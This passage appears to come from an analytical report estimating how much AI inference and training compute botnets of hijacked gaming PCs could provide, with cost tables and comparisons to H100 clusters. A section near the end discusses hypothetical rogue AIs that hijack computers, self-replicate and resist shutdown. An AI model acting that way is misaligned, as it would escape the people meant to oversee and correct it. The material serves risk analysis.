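Splitting the model across PCs avoids the problem of small copies but depends more on each PC. If owners are away for an hour on average and return at random moments, someone in a chain of 32 homes comes back about every two minutes, and the chance that all 32 cards keep working for ten minutes is about 1 in 200.

Spare copies, as in SWARM, keep the chain working when one PC leaves. But each PC that joins or returns must download the current parameters and training data for its layer, about 3 GB in the 8-billion-parameter example. This takes 79 seconds from a fast server, or seven minutes from another home. A PC that spent seven minutes of every hour downloading would lose 12% of its time, which an operator could accept. It is less certain that training would stay stable as hundreds of such PCs come and go, because the published tests used fewer and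 mostly better machines.

Some PCs will also return wrong results. Ryabinin and Gusev point out that a single faulty expert could spoil the output of a whole network. In the Covenant-72B run, a checking program tested whether a sample of the updates improved the model and looked for participants who copied others' work. On average, 24.4 participants sent updates in each round and the run used updates from 16.9 of those participants, partly because it accepted at most 20.

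The owners of infected PCs have no reward to gain by cheating, but a security company that controls one of the PCs could deliberately send false training updates. Checking for these takes computing power on machines the operator trusts, and the work grows with the number of PCs. When each card runs its own copy of a finished model, one wrong answer doesn't affect the others, and the operator can send the same question to another card.

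## A combined estimate for three kinds of work

A botnet with 20,000 gaming cards, the central estimate, could run separate copies of a small AI model about as fast as 95 H100s. If the cards had to train one model together, the botnet would only match about five H100s. Matching 10,000 H100s at the first task would take about 2 million cards, a hundred times the central estimate. There appears to be no confirmed case of anyone running AI on hijacked home PCs.

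### The inputs

The estimates for all three kinds of work use the earlier low, middle and high counts of 4,000, 20,000 and 250,000 cards, with an average peak of 40 trillion FLOP/s per card. The cards work four hours a day in the low and middle cases and twelve in the high case. The low case uses the same hours as the middle case because its card count already allows for ESEA's low output.

Mining-like work consists of small, independent pieces that fit on any card. Mining Pearl kept cards almost fully busy, so the estimate uses 90% of peak. Mining doesn't normally involve decimal arithmetic, so these FLOP/s figures are best read as an upper limit for AI work, which would reach them only if it were as easy to distribute as mining.

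Independent inference needs cards with at least 8 GB of memory, which have 94% of the computing power. These cards reach about 10% of their peak performance with long conversations and at most 39% with many short jobs. The central case uses 30%, because short jobs suit a botnet of computers whose owners may come back at any moment.

Joint training has no precedent among botnets. The best guide is a public run by Pluralis, described in *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026). Over 40 days, 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer GPUs on internet connections, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The software divided the model into seven stages, and each worker held only one. As in SWARM, faster workers got more data and batches bypassed failed workers. Workers with the same stage averaged a small part of their parameters in the background, so none had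 to wait.

The run processed 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations that the pooled chips could have done. Training this model takes about 52 billion operations per token, so:

4.2 × 52 billion ÷ 1 trillion = 22% of peak

Avraham and colleagues put this at 63% of the efficiency of H100s housed in one place, which implies that those H100s ran at 34% of peak, a normal rate. At 170,000 tokens a second, the whole network did the work of about 22 H100s running at 40% of peak.

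A botnet would struggle to do as well. A seventh of the model takes about 20 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, so it needs a card with 24 GB. Only 3% of gaming cards have that much, though they provide 10% of the computing power. The central botnet would have about 600 of these cards, and nearly all would stop at least once a day when the owner came back or switched the PC off. It would therefore have about as many departures in one day as the Pluralis run had in 40 days, which was 607.

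In tests with a smaller model, training got worse when fewer than about 85% of workers took part in the averaging, and it recovered once the failing workers were removed. The central case therefore lowers the fraction of peak from 22% to 15%, which is a judgement. The low case uses 5%, which is roughly 30% of peak multiplied by 0.15, the lowest efficiency that Rahman models for averaging copies that have drifted apart. The high case keeps the 22% and assumes 14 stages instead of seven, so that cards with 12 GB can take part.

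### The result

usable compute = cards × 40 trillion FLOP/s × share of computing power on suitable cards × hours ÷ 24 × fraction of peak

The last column converts the result into the equivalent number of H100s doing the same work all day, at 90% of their peak for mining and 40% for the other two kinds of work.

| Work and case | Cards | Share on suitable cards | Hours a day | Fraction of peak | Usable FLOP/s | H100s |
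|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining-like, low | 4,000 | 100% | 4 | 90% | 2.4 × 10^16 | 27 |
| Mining-like, central | 20,000 | 100% | 4 | 90% | 1.2 × 10^17 | 135 |
| Mining-like, high | 250,000 | 100% | 12 | 90% | 4.5 × 10^18 | 5,100 |
| Independent inference, low | 4,000 | 94% | 4 | 10% | 2.5 × 10^15 | 6 |
| Independent inference, central | 20,000 | 94% | 4 | 30% | 3.8 × 10^16 | 95 |
| Independent inference, high | 250,000 | 94% | 12 | 39% | 1.8 × 10^18 | 4,600 |
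| Joint training, low | 4,000 | 10% | 4 | 5% | 1.3 × 10^14 | 0.3 |
| Joint training, central | 20,000 | 10% | 4 | 15% | 2.0 × 10^15 | 5 |
| Joint training, high | 250,000 | 60% | 12 | 22% | 6.6 × 10^17 | 1,700 |

Ninety-five H100s would be a small order for a data centre, but with that much computing power, the central botnet could run an 8-billion-parameter model and generate about 2.3 million tokens a second, or some 500 million 300-word answers a day.

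Legitimate rental prices give a rough idea of what this computing power is worth. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) puts the rental cost of training a 2-billion-parameter model on a cluster of RTX 5090s at about $6,900 for 22,514 card-hours, or 31 cents per card-hour. At the same price per FLOP/s, the central botnet's inference would be worth about $4,400 a day, or $130,000 a month. The 15,000-machine mining botnet mentioned earlier made $25,000 a month. AI work could therefore pay better than that kind of mining, but only if the operator found enough customers, who would expect a large discount on stolen computing.

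Joint training makes much less sense. Luo and colleagues finished in under 18 days using at most 96 cards at a time, while the botnet in the central estimate would need more than three months for the same number of operations. It would save $6,900, too little for most people to justify building a botnet of 20,000 gaming PCs and continually replacing the ones it lost.

The high figure for joint training is the most doubtful number in the table. With 14 stages, the botnet would be training about 3,000 copies of the model at once, while the Pluralis run had a few dozen at most. Epoch AI's estimate of the work wasted by averaging so many copies would lower the high figure from 1,700 H100s to about 350.

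### Which factor matters most

The estimate depends most on the number of cards, which differs by a factor of 62 between the low and high cases. The hours differ by a factor of three, and the fraction of peak performance for inference differs by a factor of four. Joint training also depends heavily on memory, because requiring 24 GB instead of 8 GB cuts the available computing power by almost 90%.

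The duty cycle of four hours a day has the weakest evidence, because it rests only on assumptions about how people use their PCs. If the true figure were one hour, the central botnet would do as much inference as 24 H100s instead of 95. The card counts come from real botnets, although the central one depends on a guess about how many of Crackonosh's victims were active at once. For joint training, the fraction of peak is as uncertain as the duty cycle, since it comes from one run by willing volunteers.

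Multiplying three high values also exaggerates the top of the range, because all three are unlikely to be true together. Suppose each high value has a one-in-ten chance of being exceeded and the factors are independent. Combining their errors by adding the squares of the logarithms puts the one-in-ten value for inference at about 1,500 H100s, not 4,600. The same method raises the low end from 6 to about 14. The range is still very wide, but even its top is below the computing power of a large AI company.

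### How many PCs would match 10,000 H100s

Ten thousand H100s is a useful benchmark because it is near the low end of what serious AI development requires. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that training one of the most capable models may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs.

| Assumption | Gaming cards needed |
|---|---|
| RTX 5090s at peak rate, all day | 47,000 |
| Average cards at peak rate, all day | 250,000 |
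| Average cards at peak rate, four hours a day | 1.5 million |
| Average cards at 30% of peak, four hours a day, against H100s at 40% | 2 million |

The first row understates how hard the task is. Its 47,000 cards are only a little more than twice the central estimate, but they are RTX 5090s, and an operator can't simply choose which cards malware infects. The Steam mix implies that about 3 million RTX 4090s and 5090s are in use, or one for every 470 Windows PCs. Malware that spread at random would have to infect some 22 million PCs to find 47,000 of them, and the cards would then have to run day and night at a rate that no card sustains.

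The last row is the realistic one. Two million cards is 1% of all consumer GPUs, eight times the high estimate, and about 140 times the number of PCs that had the ESEA software. The high estimate is already based on a botnet the size of ZeroAccess. Among the fleets whose owners took part willingly, only the Ethereum miners ever had more than 2 million cards.

Keeping a botnet at that size would be as hard as building it. If infections last 30 days, the operator has to replace 67,000 cards a day. If one infected PC in seven has a gaming card, the operator has to infect about 470,000 new PCs a day, a hundred times the rate at which Smominru spread.

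These figures apply to independent work. For joint training under the central case's assumptions, the number rises to about 40 million, or a fifth of all cards in use.

### Whether a botnet is a reserve

A reserve is a stock kept until someone needs it. Comparing two hypothetical operators, each with 20,000 cards, helps show how well the word fits. One runs every card at full capacity for five days and then loses the botnet. The other runs the cards six hours a day for half a year and replaces the ones that drop out.

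| | Five days | Half a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hours for each place in the botnet | 120 | 1,095 |
| H100s' worth of inference while it lasts | 570 | 140 |
| Total in H100-hours | 68,000 | 625,000 |
| Different cards used, with 30-day infections | 20,000 | 140,000 |
| Hours from each card used | 120 | 155 |

The patient operator gets nine times as much computing, mostly by infecting seven times as many cards. Each card provides only about 30% more. Patience therefore helps a lot if the operator can easily find new victims, but little if the operator had a single chance to infect 20,000 PCs.

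Even 120 hours per card is too high an estimate. If gaming PCs are on for eight hours a day, each card runs for only 40 hours in five days, and the botnet does the work of 190 H100s instead of 570.

The short burst suits a large batch of separate jobs with a deadline, such as sorting millions of documents. Each card sends back its results as it goes, so the finished work is kept even if the botnet is lost on the fifth day. The long run suits a service with regular customers, or producing attempts for reinforcement learning. It is also better for joint training. At the central case's 15% of peak, half a year would be enough to train the Pluralis model on about 900 billion tokens, while the burst would be enough for 100 billion even if every PC stayed on.

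Neither operator can get the computing power on demand. Someone who starts from nothing and infects 670 gaming PCs a day has about 12,600 cards after a month and 18,000 after ten weeks. Keeping the botnet idle until it is needed doesn't help much, because it still loses 670 cards a day, and security companies can still find it.

A working mining botnet is closer to a reserve, because mining covers its costs until the operators want it for something else. The operators of the 2026 campaign that Microsoft described, for example, could have switched their victims' PCs to other work. But they could have used only the PCs they already had, not the 200 million gaming cards in the world. They also had little room to increase output quickly. If PCs are on for eight hours a day and their owners use them for four, running the malware during those four hours as well would only double its running time,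 and many owners would notice at once.

### Whether rogue AIs could grow on gaming cards

Some AI safety researchers worry about an AI operator. Barnett describes AI systems that could acquire computing power, copy themselves to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down, and cites 2024 work by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Barnett writes that stopping a dangerous system of this kind "could prove extraordinarily difficult". *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) similarly argues that there is "no single off switch" once an agent has left its original servers and started to multiply.

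These arguments are mainly about whether an AI could survive, rather than how large it could grow, and they hold for a botnet of gaming PCs. Some botnets have lasted for years despite attempts to remove them, and keeping a few copies of an AI running would not take 10,000 H100s.

People who think rogue AIs would be hard to contain point out that many GPUs are untracked, from RTX 4090s to H100s, and that sellers and rental companies often ask few questions about who is paying. Even if some governments bought up or confiscated the fastest gaming cards, others might not. An AI could also divide itself into hundreds of separate groups, and the police would have to find each one. The more careful defenders of this view claim only that nobody could shut down every rogue AI, not that rogue AIs could get 5% of the world's GPUs or as many as a well-funded company.

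Sceptics reply that rogue AIs would have far less computing power than the leading AI companies and would fall further behind unless those companies slowed down. If governments could agree on a slowdown, they could probably also restrict the rogue AIs' supply of computing power. More copies doing more work would be easier to detect, and sellers can refuse payments even if the police can't prevent the crimes that raise the money.

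Hijacking avoids the last problem, because the AI wouldn't have to pay anyone, but the gap in scale remains. If an AI could use every consumer GPU in the world for four hours a day at 30% of peak, it would have the equivalent of about a million H100s, or about 3% of Nvidia's main AI chips as of October 2026. The sceptics are therefore right that gaming cards can't give rogue AIs a competitive share while the AI companies keep their own chips running.

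The comparison changes if governments restrict the large data centres. Barnett discusses a treaty that would put all large groups of AI chips in monitored buildings. The rogue AI's rivals would then be slower, and hidden computing power equal to 10,000 H100s would matter much more. Better methods also reduce the computing needed for a given ability, by threefold to 60-fold a year according to estimates Barnett cites. At the threefold rate, the work that takes 2 million gaming cards today would take about 220,000 in two years, which is within the high estimate for a botnet. This is the best argument for taking gaming cards seriously in the long run, though it assumes that the work can still be divided among them.

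A capable AI may also be too large for one gaming card. The best open models take up about 1,000 GB, according to Barnett. With 6.5 GB free on an 8 GB card, one copy would have to be split across a chain of about 150 homes. If the delay between homes is 30 milliseconds, each token would take 4.5 seconds, and a 300-word answer would take half an hour. The same model fits on one or two data-centre servers, so a rogue AI that could break into computers would gain far more from one such server than from hundreds of gaming PCs.

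### Whether memory and coordination rule gaming cards out

Other sceptics go further and argue that large groups of cheap gaming cards are useless for AI, mainly because the cards have too little memory. They point out that many projects take a lot of work just to run on such cards, and that most can't be trained on them. They consider the RTX 3090, with 24 GB, a rare exception. The RTX 3080 is almost as fast but came with only 10 GB.

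*MegaTrain* (2026) describes a system that trained a 14-billion-parameter model on a single RTX 3090, at 30 trillion FLOP/s, by relying on the computer's main memory. That computer had 251 GB of main memory, and a model of that size takes 224 GB at 16 bytes per parameter. A gaming PC with 32 GB could hold at most 2 billion parameters this way, and fewer in practice because Windows also uses memory. Even with enough memory, training the 14-billion-parameter model on the recommended 20 tokens per parameter would take that card about 25 years.

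The Pluralis run is stronger evidence, because it used mostly consumer GPUs to train a model too big for any one of them. The difficulty of coordinating GPUs over the internet is therefore no longer a reason to dismiss joint training altogether. But the owners in that run chose to take part, and a botnet would lose cards much more often.

Memory limits and the difficulty of coordination rule out most gaming cards for joint training, at least with the methods demonstrated so far. They don't rule out independent inference, where each card runs its own copy of a small model. How much this matters depends on what someone can do with a very large number of those copies.

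### Whether anyone has tried it

In July 2026 the security company Flare reported an underground advertisement for a botnet that would sell AI as a service. *Mycelium Framework* (Morag, 2026) calls it the first such offer that Flare had seen. The seller claimed that the software sorts infected machines by their processors, graphics cards, AI models and stolen accounts, then gives each one suitable work, such as running a model or guessing passwords.

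The seller provided no source code and no proof that the software had ever run. Morag found no other trace of it and suspects that an AI helped write the 1,700-word text. The article still calls the claims technically credible, because criminals have already used nearly all the parts separately. Flare sells a service that monitors such advertisements, so it has an interest in treating them as important.

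Even if the software exists, it may have little to do with gaming PCs. In the service tiers that Morag describes, the most valuable work goes to machines with stolen access to commercial models such as GPT-4 or Claude, and bulk work goes to machines that already run their own model. The advertised break-in tools are for business servers. A criminal with a stolen account can use a far better model than any that fits on an 8 GB card, which may be one reason nobody seems to have built a botnet to use these cards.

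The malware in the campaign that Microsoft described already collected the information an operator would need to sort machines by which AI model they could run, including each machine's total memory. These operators used the information for mining.

The closest documented case involves computers that their owners left open by mistake. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports a 293-day scan of the internet that found about 175,000 machines running Ollama, a program for using AI models on one's own hardware, that would accept requests from strangers. More than half were on the kind of networks that serve homes, though another classification put the residential and telecom share at 32%.

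These machines give some support to the estimate for independent inference. Nearly three-quarters of their models were in 4-bit formats, and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, about what fits on an ordinary gaming card. But the total number of machines can greatly exaggerate the usable capacity. Over a third appeared only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Only about 5,000 were both highly capable and online 87% of the time. Machines on home networks held more models on average than others but were less often running one.

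Criminals have apparently started to sell access to such machines. An article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC cites the security company Pillar Security on a group that looks for open AI systems and resells their computing power. The evidence is second-hand, and the group isn't running a botnet because it doesn't need to infect anything, but the report suggests that stolen AI computing has buyers.

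Botnets already serve the AI industry in another way. The operators of Aisuru, a botnet of at least 700,000 devices such as poorly secured household electronics, rent out their victims' internet connections. According to Krebs on Security (2025), experts say the supply of such connections is helping companies and others collect data for AI projects without being blocked. These customers are paying for home IP addresses, and the devices' processors are far too weak to run AI models.
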